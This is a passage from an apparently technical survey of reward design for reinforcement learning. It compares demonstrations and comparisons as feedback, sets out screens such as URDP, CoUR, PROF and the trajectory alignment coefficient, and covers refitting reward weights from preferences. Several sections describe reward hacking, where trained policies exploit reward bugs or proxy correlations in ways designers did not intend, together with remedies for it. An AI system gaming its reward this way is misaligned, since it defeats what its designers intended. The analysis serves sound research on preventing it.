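Bıyık and colleagues give a separate argument for starting with demonstrations. In their system, the robot chooses which questions to ask, and it can choose better ones after seeing demonstrations. It has no control over what the person demonstrates, so a demonstration gives the same information whenever it arrives. They prove that collecting demonstrations first gives at least as much information as asking the questions first. However, the proof assumes the person provides demonstrations in either case, so it doesn't show that they are worth the five minutes.

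### How human error changes the choice

The drawer example so far has compared a perfect demonstration with an imperfect comparison. To treat them equally, suppose that opening the right drawer has a return of 2.2 and anything else has a return of 0. With the reliability parameter β at 1, the Bradley–Terry formula then gives one wrong answer in ten. Suppose also that the person could produce 40 different demonstrations. Four of them each open a different drawer, and the other 36 open nothing. The same formula, applied to all 40 options, gives these results:

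| Reliability β | Gain from a demonstration (bits) | Gain from a comparison (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 1.98 | 1.00 |

At β = 1, the person fails to open any drawer in 75 per cent of demonstrations, and the learner gets no information from those attempts. The comparison excludes failed attempts from the options, so even an unreliable person gives a fairly informative answer. At β = 4, the person nearly always opens the right drawer, and the demonstration's larger set of options becomes an advantage.

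In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) compared kinds of feedback on grid maps with four colours of tile and 1,000 possible rewards. Demonstrations were the most informative kind from highly reliable people, while comparisons were more informative from less reliable ones. The reliability parameter, β, was the same for every kind of feedback, so this reversal didn't depend on demonstrations being harder to give. Their analysis also identifies an effect that counts against comparisons. When the reward could depend on many features, a comparison may well test one that doesn't matter to the person, and then the answer is random.

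The learner therefore needs a good estimate of β, both to choose the question and to interpret the answer. Ghosal and colleagues tested these uses separately in simulation. In one case, the person was poor at demonstrations (β = 0.1) and very good at comparisons (β = 10), but the learner assumed β = 1 for everything. Correcting the estimate mattered particularly for choosing the question. In another case, the learner assumed β = 10 when the true values were 1 or lower and demonstrations were the most reliable kind of feedback. It still mostly asked for demonstrations but gave them too much weight, so correcting the estimate mattered more for interpreting the answers.

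Overestimating the person's reliability does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose the person wants a top drawer but mistakenly picks the video of the bottom two. If the learner assumes β = 1, the odds of the right drawer against either bottom one fall by a factor of 9, and further questions can correct the mistake. If it assumes β = 4, they fall by a factor of about 6,600. Asking again would seem to offer almost no information, so a learner that stops when the expected information no longer justifies another question would settle on the bottom drawers. Ghosal and colleagues recommend a low estimate of reliability when a good one isn't available.

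They also estimated β for seven real people by giving them a known reward and asking for feedback that matched it. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. To make the demonstrations difficult, the marker moved six steps per second and kept sliding if the person didn't press a key. The β used to learn each reward was estimated from feedback on the other four. Compared with assuming β = 1, this improved learning from demonstrations, and the improvement was larger when the learner actively chose between demonstrations and comparisons. It made no significant difference for comparisons alone, which people answered almost perfectly.

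The study is small, and calibration requires people to act on a reward that someone else gave them. A single β also can't represent every kind of mistake. In simulations, fitting β helped when the demonstrator was short-sighted, but not when the demonstrator consistently overestimated the chance of good outcomes.

### From a better reward to a better policy

Information about the reward helps a designer only if it leads to a better policy. Metz and colleagues tested whether it does in their six-way comparison, in which descriptions generally did best, but they didn't choose queries actively. In three environments, some of the learned rewards produced policies as good as the experts that had generated the feedback. In others, including swimming and a four-legged walking task, the policies were significantly worse than those trained on the true reward.

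The correlation between a learned reward and the true one was a poor predictor of how well the policy would perform. On a simulated humanoid, policies came close to expert level with weakly correlated rewards, especially those learned from demonstrations. On the four-legged task, the rewards correlated well, but the policies still fell short. A query that brings the learner's reward closer to the intended one may therefore improve the policy only slightly.

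When Metz and colleagues added errors to the feedback, rewards learned from ratings and comparisons lost more of their correlation with the true reward than those learned from descriptions. Moderate errors sometimes improved the trained policy, particularly with corrections, possibly because the errors stopped the reward model from relying on pairs that were almost equal.

Combining all six kinds of feedback had mixed results. Metz and colleagues averaged the predictions of the six reward models, and in a second version gave more weight to models with lower uncertainty. On a running task, HalfCheetah, the combination matched the best single kind. On a two-legged walking task, it did no better than the average single kind, and sometimes worse. In earlier trials on HalfCheetah, where corrections were the weakest kind, every pair without them did better than either of its two kinds alone. This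 is only one task with four runs per setting, but it suggests that a learner shouldn't ask for every kind of feedback just because all of them are available.

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, 2021) proposes a rule for choosing questions that is closer to what the designer needs. The learner tracks which policies could still be best and asks the question from which it would learn most about the difference in return between them. If the arm could open all four drawers without lowering its return, finding out which one the person wants would still gain 2 bits but wouldn't change what the arm should do, so Lindner's rule would give that question no value. The rule also works with different kinds of query, such as ratings of single states and preferences between trajectories.

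### Adding the cost of a training run

All of these calculations need a list of possible rewards with prior probabilities. If the person wants every drawer shut, none of the four rewards is right, but the answers can still reduce the entropy and make the learner confident in a wrong reward. Even when the list is adequate, the prior can matter a great deal. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, the prior strongly affected the reward achieved after ten questions.

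The rule also assigns 0 bits to a log of reward terms, because the log for a given candidate reward would look the same whichever drawer the person wanted. To count what the log shows about learning, the rule would have to measure uncertainty about which candidate reward will train a good policy.

The costs in these methods are mostly costs to people. Bıyık and colleagues' examples all concern the person who answers, and Ghosal and colleagues leave costs to future work. On a small grid map, a planner can find the best path under any reward, so there are no training runs to save. A designer who has to train a policy for each candidate could instead score a question by the time it saves:

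saving = T × (N − N′) − t − T × k

T is the length of a training run. N is the expected number of runs without the answer, and N′ is the expected number with it. The person spends time t on the question, and k extra runs are needed to produce the behavior they judge.

In the drawer example, suppose there is one candidate reward for each drawer, and the designer trains them one at a time, most probable first, until the arm opens the right drawer. This takes an average of 2.5 runs without feedback, 1 after a perfect demonstration, and 1.7 after a comparison that the person answers wrongly one time in ten. If each run takes 30 minutes, the demonstration saves 45 minutes of training but takes five minutes to give, for a net saving of 40 minutes. The comparison's net saving is about 24 minutes, even though it gives far more information per minute of the person's time. If each run took only five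 minutes, the comparison would save more, with a net saving of 3.75 minutes compared with 2.5 for the demonstration.

Scoring quick questions in batches works better. Six comparisons, three on each of the two ways of dividing the drawers, take 90 seconds. If each run takes half an hour, these comparisons save about 42 minutes, slightly more than the demonstration does. For the Gran Turismo team, whose runs take two days, a single comparison would save about 38 hours.

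In these figures, a minute of computing counts the same as a minute of a person's time. The figures also depend on the uncertain assumptions that one run is enough to show whether a candidate works and that the reward for the right drawer can train a policy to open it.

The last term in the formula matters most for comparisons. Comparing two recordings that the designer already has requires no extra run. If one of the recordings must come from a newly trained policy, the comparison uses 30 minutes of training to save 24, so it is worth asking for only if that run was already planned. CARD also reuses stored trajectories, but it simply skips training when a revised reward ranks them badly and doesn't estimate any of these probabilities.

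## Can a reward be rejected before any policy is trained on it?

A designer saves a training run each time they discard a bad reward function before training. Screening a reward function takes seconds or minutes, because a program only has to compare pieces of code, execute the function or add up its rewards along recorded trajectories. A screen is useful if it discards rewards that would have trained poor policies and keeps the ones that would have worked.

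### Does the code run?

The simplest way to reject a reward before training is to test whether its code runs. The software from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* checks that a candidate's code parses, defines a function of the expected form and uses no forbidden commands. It then runs the function for one simulator step, with a limit of 60 seconds, and checks that the output consists of finite numbers in the right shape. In the Gran Turismo system, Ma and colleagues run each reward function on random states and actions and send any error message back to the language model until the code passes.

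These tests matter most when the model makes many coding mistakes, as in Eureka, where 17 per cent of the programs failed to execute. They can still miss a bug that appears only in a rare situation. For example, a reward that divides by zero when the hand touches the handle would pass a one-step test with the hand in the air.

An execution test gives no information about what a policy will learn. The eight button-pressing rewards described at the start all passed this test, including the one whose policy never pressed the button.

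### Comparing candidates with one another

When a language model writes 16 rewards for one task, many of them contain the same terms. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, use this repetition to decide how many training runs each candidate deserves. Their system, URDP, compares the terms in different candidates by their wording and by their meaning. It treats two terms as the same if either similarity reaches about 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. The uncertainty of a term is then

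U = 1 − (number of candidates containing the term) / (number of candidates)

If 14 of 16 candidates include a term for reaching the handle, that term has an uncertainty of 0.125, while a penalty for jerky movement that only one candidate includes has an uncertainty of 0.94.

URDP drops candidates that have the same terms as another candidate, even if their weights differ, because a separate step sets the weights. Ma and colleagues found that the rewards generated for Gran Turismo also differed mainly in their weights. After they retuned the weights, the generated rewards had an average correlation of nearly 1 with one of the best rewards from their searches.

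URDP gives more training runs to candidates with unusual terms, because rare terms are sometimes useful. It multiplies the maximum number of tuning runs by the candidate's overall uncertainty, so with a maximum of ten, a candidate with an uncertainty of 0.8 gets up to eight runs and one with 0.2 gets up to two. On a task where a robot hand turns an object, one useful rare term was a penalty on angular velocity, and policies trained without it did worse.

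#### Tuning the weights

URDP sets the weights by Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good settings when each trial is expensive. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, which predicts a range of scores for every untried setting. It then tries the setting with the largest expected improvement:

EI(θ) = E[ max(0, f(θ) − y*) ]

Here θ is a set of weights, f(θ) is the success rate of a policy trained with them, and y* is the best success rate so far. Suppose y* is 60 per cent. A set of weights that is certain to reach 62 per cent has an expected improvement of 2 points. One that is equally likely to reach 40 or 75 per cent has an expected improvement of 7.5 points, so the method tries it first.

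Each trial is a training run, so this step uses runs as well as saving them. URDP reduces the number of trials by discouraging large changes to the weights of uncertain terms. On the Isaac Gym tasks, it matched or beat ordinary Bayesian optimisation using 80 per cent as many runs.

Yang and colleagues counted the average number of training runs that each system needed to reach its best result:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Eureka | URDP | Reduction |
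|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym | 9 | 68.7 | 39.5 | 42% |
| Two-handed manipulation | 20 | 80.1 | 57.8 | 28% |
| ManiSkill2 | 6 | 98.7 | 32.3 | 67% |

URDP reportedly needed 52.4 per cent of Eureka's runs. That figure weights the three benchmarks' averages equally, although one has 20 tasks and another has six. Weighting every task equally gives about 61 per cent.

Both the screen and the tuning reduce the number of runs. When Yang and colleagues removed the screen, success rates stayed about the same but the system needed significantly more runs. Separate tuning probably helps because language models are poor at choosing numbers. Eureka's results got worse during the search on 23 per cent of Isaac Gym tasks, and in three quarters of those cases the model had changed only the weights.

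#### Rewriting the unusual terms

Mo (2026), in *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning*, also treats disagreement between versions of the code as uncertainty, but responds to it differently. The system, CoUR, generates several versions of each term and scores it as

U = 1 − max(textual similarity, semantic similarity)

Textual similarity can be measured by the number of edits needed to turn one piece of code into another. Semantic similarity is measured with CodeBERT, a neural network that represents pieces of code that do similar things by similar lists of numbers. If the highest similarity between versions of a term is 0.7, the term's uncertainty is 0.3.

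The language model rewrites the terms with high scores, and CoUR keeps the most consistent version. CoUR may therefore remove what makes a term unusual, whereas URDP would give that term extra tuning runs. With this step, CoUR needed 20 per cent fewer training iterations on average to reach the same performance.

CoUR then tunes each term separately by Bayesian optimisation and recombines them. This makes each search smaller, but it requires a measure of success for every term and can miss interactions between terms. In the drawer task, for example, the right weight for staying close to the handle depends on the weight for opening the drawer.

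Neither uncertainty score measures whether a reward is right. If a language model tends to give the arm too much reward for holding the handle, most of its candidates will contain that mistake. The mistake will then get a low uncertainty score, and finding it will require evidence from outside the code.

### A score for agreement with preferences

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a score for how well a reward agrees with a person's preferences. Someone first judges pairs of trajectories. A program then computes each trajectory's return under the candidate reward and checks which of the two the reward ranks higher. The trajectory alignment coefficient is

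σ = (P − Q) / √( (P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y) )

P is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs that only the reward ranks as equal, and Y is the number that only the person ranks as equal. The coefficient is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement, and a reward that ranks trajectories at random scores about 0.

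Suppose a designer has ranked the two episodes in each of ten pairs of drawer episodes, with no ties. One candidate reward ranks seven pairs the same way as the designer and three the opposite way, so its coefficient is (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4.

Another candidate gives 50 points when the drawer opens and nothing otherwise. Four of the ten pairs compare a success with a failure, and this reward ranks all four correctly. The other six compare two failures, such as an arm that touched the handle and one that never moved, and the reward gives both the same score. Its coefficient is 4/√(10 × 4), or 0.63. This is higher than the first candidate's, although an untrained arm may never receive any points from this reward.

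The formula weights every pair equally. Ranking two failures in the wrong order lowers the score as much as ranking a failure above a success, even if only the second mistake would change the best policy. A strict cut-off could therefore discard a reward that trains well.

The coefficient can also cover uncertain outcomes. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a reward gives a safe drive a return of 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A driver who completes the trip 90 per cent of the time and crashes otherwise has an average return of 4, so the reward ranks this driver above the parked car. Most people would rather leave the car parked. If they agree with the reward's other rankings, they disagree with it on one of the six pairs formed by the four options, which gives a coefficient of 0.67. To correct the disagreement, the designer would have to lower the return for a crash below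 −90.

Muslimani and colleagues prove that potential shaping and positive rescaling leave the coefficient unchanged under the conditions described earlier. The coefficient therefore can't show which of two rewards that differ only in these ways is easier to learn from. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) uses the same formula to learn rewards as well as tune them.

### Ten rewards and five training runs

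The Gran Turismo system uses this coefficient to choose which rewards to train on. Ma and colleagues gave it the deliberately vague task of "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". In each of four rounds, GPT-4o wrote ten rewards, each a weighted sum of simpler terms. The system ranked them by their agreement with earlier preferences and trained agents on the top five. Its version of the coefficient leaves out ties, so it equals agreements minus disagreements, divided by the number of pairs.

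GPT-4.1 then compared every pair of the five agents using video and a record of states and actions, which gave ten preferences per round. The system combined these into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model. A person watched the top agent and wrote comments, and GPT-4o used the comments, the agent's reward and its training log to write the next ten rewards. The system also added GPT-4.1's preferences to the stored set for later screening.

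A search therefore trained 20 agents at the shortened length, instead of the 40 it would have trained without the screen.

Ma and colleagues trained agents at full length on the final rewards and compared them with GT Sophy, a champion-level racing agent with a reward that experts had refined over a long period. Each agent started last in four-lap races against 19 of the game's built-in drivers. An agent was placed last if it spent more time in collisions or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy agents. This rule favoured GT Sophy, because none of its five agents could exceed a limit set by the worst of them.

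| Version (ten searches each) | Agents trained per search | Met the driving standard | Better average finish than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 20 | 10 | 3 |
| One reward per round, as in Text2Reward | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Full system with a language model's comments instead of a person's | 20 | 3 | 1 |

In its best search, the full system produced an agent that finished an average of 243 metres behind the leader, compared with 318 metres for GT Sophy and 549 for an expert human player. That is a strong result for a search that began with one sentence. But the table doesn't show whether the screen helped, because the full system also trained five times as many agents as the Text2Reward version. A fairer test would compare the full system with a version that trained on five randomly chosen rewards out of the ten. The version that replaced the person's comments kept the screen, but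 only three of its searches met the driving standard, so the comments seem to have mattered a great deal.

#### How many preferences are enough?

The judge's preferences matched people's reasonably well. Ten people who knew the game compared agents from ten of the rounds, and the judge agreed with them 74 per cent of the time. They agreed with one another 79 per cent of the time. The judge's agreement with them fell to 63 per cent when it had only video, and to 71 per cent when it had only the record of states and actions.

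The number of preferences was a bigger problem. Ma and colleagues pooled all 400 preferences from the ten searches and drew samples of different sizes. For each sample, they computed every reward's coefficient and checked how often the reward with the higher coefficient had produced the agent that the judge preferred. The predictions were comfortably better than guessing only when the sample had about 100 preferences or more. Even 100 may be too few, because the 400 preferences being predicted included those in the sample.

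A single search never had that many preferences. The screen had none in the first round, 10 in the second, 20 in the third and 30 in the fourth. Ma and colleagues conclude that the screen was unlikely to have helped much.

A small sample of preferences can easily rank two rewards in the wrong order. Suppose one reward agrees with 70 per cent of the judge's preferences in the long run and another with 60 per cent. If their errors are independent and a coin toss settles ties, the worse reward ranks higher about 32 per cent of the time with ten preferences, 21 per cent with 30 and 7 per cent with 100.

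Mistakes by the judge make it harder to tell two rewards apart. If a quarter of the judge's labels are wrong at random, a reward that agrees with 70 per cent of the correct labels will agree with only 60 per cent of the judge's, and one that agrees with 60 per cent of the correct labels will agree with only 55 per cent of the judge's. This halves the gap between the two rewards, so telling them apart takes about four times as many comparisons.

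The comparisons also need to be varied. Ten preferences among five agents involve only five trajectories, and a consistent judge's ranking of those five determines all ten answers. A hundred comparisons from many agents are likely to reveal more than a hundred that reuse the same few.

### A check that every reward passed

A reward can also be tested against a demonstration, because a good reward should score an expert higher than a poor policy. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tried this while developing a new method on four difficult Meta-World tasks, including drawer opening. Before training, the program checked that each candidate reward scored Meta-World's scripted expert higher than a policy that acted at random. Claude Opus 5 wrote roughly 600 candidate rewards, and the check rejected none of them.

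The test was easy to pass. Even the faulty drawer reward from the first section would pass it, because an arm that moves at random rarely touches the handle and earns almost no reward. The test would catch the fault only if it included an episode where the arm holds the handle until time runs out. CARD's order check, which compares stored successes with stored failures, can include such an episode if an earlier policy produced one.

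The benchmark's results with and without the check are mixed. In one pair of configurations, average task success was 0.01 below the baseline method with or without the check. In another, it was 0.13 above the baseline with the check and 0.01 above without it, though the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. The check never blocked a candidate, but the configurations that included it also showed the language model and the judge how much reward the expert earned. If the difference is real, it must come from that extra feedback.

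Sun, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *PROF*, use a harder version of the test. They work with offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from a fixed set of recordings without trying anything new. Their system compares the return of one expert trajectory with the returns of all the other recordings. It also compares it with 10,000 copies of the expert trajectory to which it has added small random errors. The candidate's score is

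S = ½ (share of recordings that don't beat the expert) + ½ (share of noisy copies that score below the expert)

with a margin of 1 per cent on the expert's return, since another recording may be equally good. A random policy is easy to tell from an expert, but a slightly altered copy of the expert is much closer.

PROF generates five rewards and asks a language model why the highest-scoring one is better than the lowest. It uses the answer to write five more, and trains a policy only on the reward it finally selects. Across nine walking and running datasets, the policies' total score was 725, compared with 692 for the same algorithm trained on the benchmark's own reward. Across six maze datasets, the total was 409 with PROF's rewards and 378 with the benchmark's.

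More revision eventually made the policies worse, even though PROF always kept the highest-scoring reward. The best results came after one round on the walking and running tasks and after two on the mazes. Sun and colleagues suggest that further feedback added little and that more revision risked reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high reward in ways the designer didn't intend. A screen becomes less reliable when a search repeatedly optimizes against it, because the search can find rewards that pass the screen without improving the policy.

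### States that nobody recorded

Screening a reward against recorded behavior suits offline learning because the algorithm keeps the policy close to that behavior. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a new policy can reach situations that aren't in the recordings, where the screen hasn't tested the reward.

Even a small average error on the recordings can lead to a large loss. Suppose a designer has 20 drawer episodes of 500 steps each, or 10,000 steps. On one step, the gripper presses against the edge of the drawer, and a bug in the reward adds 10 points. The average error is only 0.001 points per step, too small to change most rankings. But a policy that learns to hold the gripper there for 400 steps collects 4,000 undeserved points before discounting, far more than it would get by opening the drawer.

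*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking in a way that covers this problem. The definition starts with a base policy, which represents the behavior the designer had in mind. The written reward counts as a reasonable proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward on the states and actions the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy that earns less true reward than the base policy.

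In a traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars try to improve the flow among human drivers. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes because the two are correlated when people drive normally. Once the cars optimised average speed, the correlation broke down and commutes became longer than under the base policy. The same thing happened in simulations of pandemic policy and blood glucose control, and in language-model training.

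A screen based on recordings tests only the first part of this definition. The correlation can be high even if the two rewards differ enormously in states that the base policy never visits.

One remedy is to keep the new policy near the tested behavior. Laidlaw and colleagues do this by subtracting a penalty from the reward when the policy visits different states and actions from the base policy. They prove that the proxy reward minus a suitable penalty gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. The penalty can be smaller when the proxy and true rewards are more strongly correlated. This method helps less if every recording comes from an arm that has never opened the drawer, because the policy must then depart from the recorded behavior to succeed.

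*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) instead trains the policy against the worst reward that has a given correlation with the true one. This method had consistently better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method across several environments. Both methods change how the policy learns, so they can reduce the harm from mistakenly accepting a bad reward, but they can't identify that reward before training.

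Another remedy is to update the evidence as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies a reward model that is fitted to a language model's outputs before reinforcement learning and becomes less suitable as training changes those outputs. Refitting the reward model at intervals, with more weight on examples that resemble the current outputs, significantly improved the results. The equivalent in reward design is to add recordings from each newly trained policy to the evidence used to screen rewards.

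### Correct rankings that teach nothing

A reward that passes every order check may still be too flat to learn from, like the one given only when the drawer is open.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, analyse this problem for language models. They measure how much the reward varies across the outputs that the model is likely to produce at the start of training. If V is the average variance, the time needed to improve the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least

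constant × V^(−1/3)

If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The result is about the reward the model trains on, but the slowdown applies to the true reward as well.

A reward's accuracy, meaning the share of pairs it ranks correctly, doesn't guarantee that a policy will learn from it quickly. For a simplified kind of policy, Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward can be arbitrarily slower to learn from than one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. This can happen when the inaccurate reward scores a few good outputs well above the ones the model usually produces, while the accurate reward clearly separates only outputs that the model almost never produces.

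The same reward can also have high variance for one starting policy and low variance for another. A reward for opening the drawer may work well for an arm that already pulls on the handle but fail for one that starts from random movements. A screen that uses only the reward and a fixed set of recordings can't detect this difference.

A designer could also run the starting policy for a few hundred episodes, without training it, and check whether the candidate reward's returns differ between episodes. The returns need to be on a common scale, because multiplying a reward by ten multiplies its variance by 100 without making the task any clearer. This test would flag the reward given only for an open drawer. It wouldn't catch a reward for waving the arm, which varies a lot between episodes, so the designer would still need an order check.

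### When screening pays

Screening is most useful when good candidates are rare. If only one of ten rewards would train a successful policy, training on five chosen at random finds it half the time, while choosing the five with a reliable screen would nearly always find it. If five of the ten would work, a random choice of five misses all of them only once in 252 attempts, so even a perfect screen barely improves the chance of finding one. Weak language models write fewer good rewards, so they should benefit more from screening than strong ones, particularly from execution tests and simple order checks.

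Screening a reward takes about the same time however long the training run would be, so rejecting one saves far more time in Gran Turismo, where runs are longer, than on Meta-World. An unreliable screen is harder to justify when runs are short, because training soon gives direct evidence about the policy. But if the number of runs is fixed, a screen that is no better than chance does little harm. Writing ten rewards and training on five at random gives about the same result as writing five, apart from the extra use of the language model.

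An order check mainly requires a large and varied set of comparisons. Ma and colleagues suggest collecting an initial set before the search or running larger searches. A team that searches for a reward on the same task more than once could also reuse its old preferences. The ten Gran Turismo searches each started without any preferences, although together they produced 400.

With a strong model, recordings of earlier failures, such as one of the arm holding the handle, are probably the most valuable part of that set.

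## How can preferences improve a reward without a new training run?

A comparison that exposes a bad reward function also contains information about how to repair it. Most of the reward functions that language models write are weighted sums:

R(s, a) = w₁m₁(s, a) + w₂m₂(s, a) + …

Each m is a term, such as the hand's closeness to the handle, and each w is its weight. The terms make up the reward's structure. A program can total each term separately over a recorded trajectory, and the return is the weighted sum of these totals. The totals don't depend on the weights, so a computer can rescore a thousand stored trajectories under new weights in a fraction of a second, without running the simulator.

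A language model or an engineer can therefore write the terms, while preferences between stored trajectories set the weights. Much of the effort in a reward search goes into weights. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, later rounds mainly tune coefficients and make few large changes to the structure, which is probably why extra rounds improve the reward less and less. In a search like Eureka's, testing each of those adjustments takes a training run.

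*MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets weights separately without using preferences. It keeps a pool of terms that a language model can add to, delete from or rewrite, and sets their weights partly from the language model's assessment and partly from how closely each term followed the task score during training. It outperformed earlier systems by 25.2 per cent on locomotion tasks and 6.6 per cent on manipulation tasks. But a term can rise along with success without having caused it, and measuring these correlations requires completed training runs, whereas preferences need only recordings.

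### Refitting the drawer reward

The simplified drawer reward from earlier gave a return of a × opening + b × closeness. Trajectory A, which opens the drawer, returns a + 2b, and trajectory B, which only holds the handle, returns 5b. With the faulty weights a = 2 and b = 1, B's return is higher by 1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a judge with this reward would prefer A only 27 per cent of the time.

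To refit the weights, a program makes the judge's actual answer more probable. The usual loss for this is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of that probability:

L = −log P(A preferred to B) = log( 1 + exp(3b − a) )

The program moves a and b a small distance in the direction that lowers L fastest. With a step size of 0.1, the first step gives a = 2.07 and b = 0.78, and the second gives a = 2.13 and b = 0.61. A's return is now 3.35 and B's is 3.05, so the reward ranks them correctly after two steps of arithmetic.

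If the program continued for long with only this comparison, it would keep lowering b. By the time the formula gave A a 91 per cent chance of winning, b would be negative and the arm would lose reward for approaching the handle. A second comparison, in which the judge prefers holding the handle to not moving at all, prevents this because it requires b to be positive.

### Critics written by a language model

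Li, Hao and colleagues (2025) built a reward search, R*, around this division. It extends Eureka and keeps a population of reward functions split into modules. A language model rewrites some of them. A quarter of each new batch comes from inserting a term from one stored reward into another, which doesn't require the language model.

R* has the language model write several critics, programs that compare two short segments of recorded trajectories and label one as better. R* keeps a label only when at least three of five critics agree. It then refits each reward's numeric parameters to the kept labels with the Bradley–Terry loss.

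A critic can be simpler than a reward function. For the drawer, it could rank segments by how far the drawer is open and use the hand's distance from the handle only to break ties. It doesn't have to specify how many centimetres of approach are worth one centimetre of opening, because refitting the reward to many such rankings determines that trade-off. Short segments also provide more information about shaping terms than complete trajectories do.

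Voting removes some errors. If five critics are each right 80 per cent of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority is right 94 per cent of the time. A three-vote threshold discards a pair only if critics can declare a tie, because otherwise at least three of the five always agree. Requiring all five to agree would raise accuracy to 99.9 per cent but keep only a third of the pairs.

The weak point of R* is the independence of its critics, since one language model writes all of them. If the model misinterprets the task, the five programs will probably share the error and agree with one another. Because R* needs no human labeling, no person corrects the labels.

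On eight robotic manipulation tasks, agents trained on R*'s rewards learned faster and reached higher final success than agents trained on Eureka's. R* and Eureka differ in both the structure search and the refitting, so this comparison doesn't show how much the refitting contributed.

R* still has to train policies on its candidates to get the benchmark scores it ranks them by. The refit saves the trial runs that would otherwise be needed to find good weights, whereas URDP trains a policy for every set of weights it tries.

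### Eleven people and eight weights

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* reports an experiment in which people finished setting the reward weights by hand before any training began. The task was Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a small craft must land on a pad. Its reward has eight terms: distance to the pad, speed, tilt, leg contact, use of each of the two kinds of engine, crashing, and landing safely.

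The participants were 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners, all with a master's degree or a doctorate. One of the researchers had compared 148 pairs of video clips, and each participant received 15 of the pairs with the researcher's choices. The participants adjusted the reward's weights until they were satisfied. After every change, they saw the new return of both trajectories in each pair. Six of them also saw the trajectory alignment coefficient, which measures how well the reward's rankings match the preferences. The other five could have counted the disagreements themselves, so the coefficient only saved the six from counting.

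The researchers then trained five agents on each person's final reward. They took five versions of each agent from near the end of training and ran each version for five episodes, or 125 landing attempts per reward. An attempt counted as a success if at least one leg touched down on the pad. The average success rate was 63 per cent for people who had seen the coefficient and 20 per cent for those who hadn't.

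| Alignment coefficient of final reward | Coefficient shown? | Adjustments | Landing success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | Yes | 89 | 99% |
| 0.76 | Yes | 80 | 100% |
| 0.75 | Yes | 19 | 60% |
| 0.73 | Yes | 55 | 17% |
| 0.68 | No | 8 | 0% |
| 0.64 | No | 86 | 99% |
| 0.62 | Yes | 5 | 100% |
| 0.61 | No | 21 | 0% |
| 0.42 | Yes | 16 | 0% |
| 0.41 | No | 54 | 0% |
| 0.24 | No | 79 | 0% |

The difference between the groups was statistically significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.042), but it depends on only 11 people. Four of the six who saw the coefficient produced a reward that worked more than half the time, compared with one of the other five. If the coefficient made no difference, chance would produce a split at least this favourable about 18 per cent of the time.

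The individual rewards are more informative than the averages. A low coefficient reliably indicated a bad reward. The three rewards with coefficients below 0.5 never produced a landing on the pad, and each had a weight with an obviously wrong sign. Two rewarded the lander for moving away from the pad, and the third gave it 20 points for crashing.

Coefficients between 0.6 and 0.74 barely predicted whether agents would succeed. Two participants gave 10 points for a safe landing, −10 for a crash, −1 for distance and 1 for leg contact. One also penalised engine use and put ten times as much weight on tilt as the other. That reward had the higher coefficient, 0.68 against 0.62, but its agents never landed on the pad, while the other's always did. Another participant's reward, with a coefficient of 0.73, gave zero weight to everything except a safe landing. It ranks successes above failures but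 gives agents very little to learn from, and they succeeded 17 per cent of the time.

People who saw the coefficient made only slightly fewer adjustments, 44 on average compared with 50 for the others, and individuals in both groups ranged from fewer than ten to more than 80. But those who saw it reported a workload about 30 per cent lower. The larger saving was in training, since the 11 participants made 512 adjustments between them without any training runs.

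### Letting a program adjust the weights

A program could make these adjustments itself if it could tell which direction improves the coefficient. The coefficient is awkward for this because it changes only when a pair switches order, and most small changes to the weights don't switch any. The same paper therefore proposes a smooth version, Soft-TAC:

S = average over pairs of y × tanh( α ( G(1) − G(2) ) )

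G(1) and G(2) are the returns of the two trajectories, and y is 1 if the judge prefers the first and −1 if the judge prefers the second. Tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and α sets its steepness. The program minimises 1 − S. As α grows, each pair counts as almost 1 or −1, and S approaches the ordinary coefficient for preferences without ties.

Soft-TAC is closely related to cross-entropy. With α = 1, its loss on a pair is twice the Bradley–Terry probability of the opposite preference, with both returns doubled. Cross-entropy takes a logarithm instead, so its loss grows without limit as the reward contradicts a label more strongly, whereas Soft-TAC's loss never exceeds 2.

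This changes how much a wrong label can affect the weights. Suppose the reward correctly puts one trajectory 5 points ahead of another, but the judge chose the worse one by mistake. Under cross-entropy, the slope of the loss for that pair is 0.99, close to its maximum, so the pair keeps moving the weights in the wrong direction. Under Soft-TAC, the slope is about 0.0002.

#### How far the tolerance goes

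The tolerance to wrong labels has a short explanation. For any pair, the Soft-TAC losses for the two possible labels add up to 2. If the loss with the correct label is L and the judge gives the wrong label with probability η, the expected loss is

(1 − η)L + η(2 − L) = (1 − 2η)L + 2η

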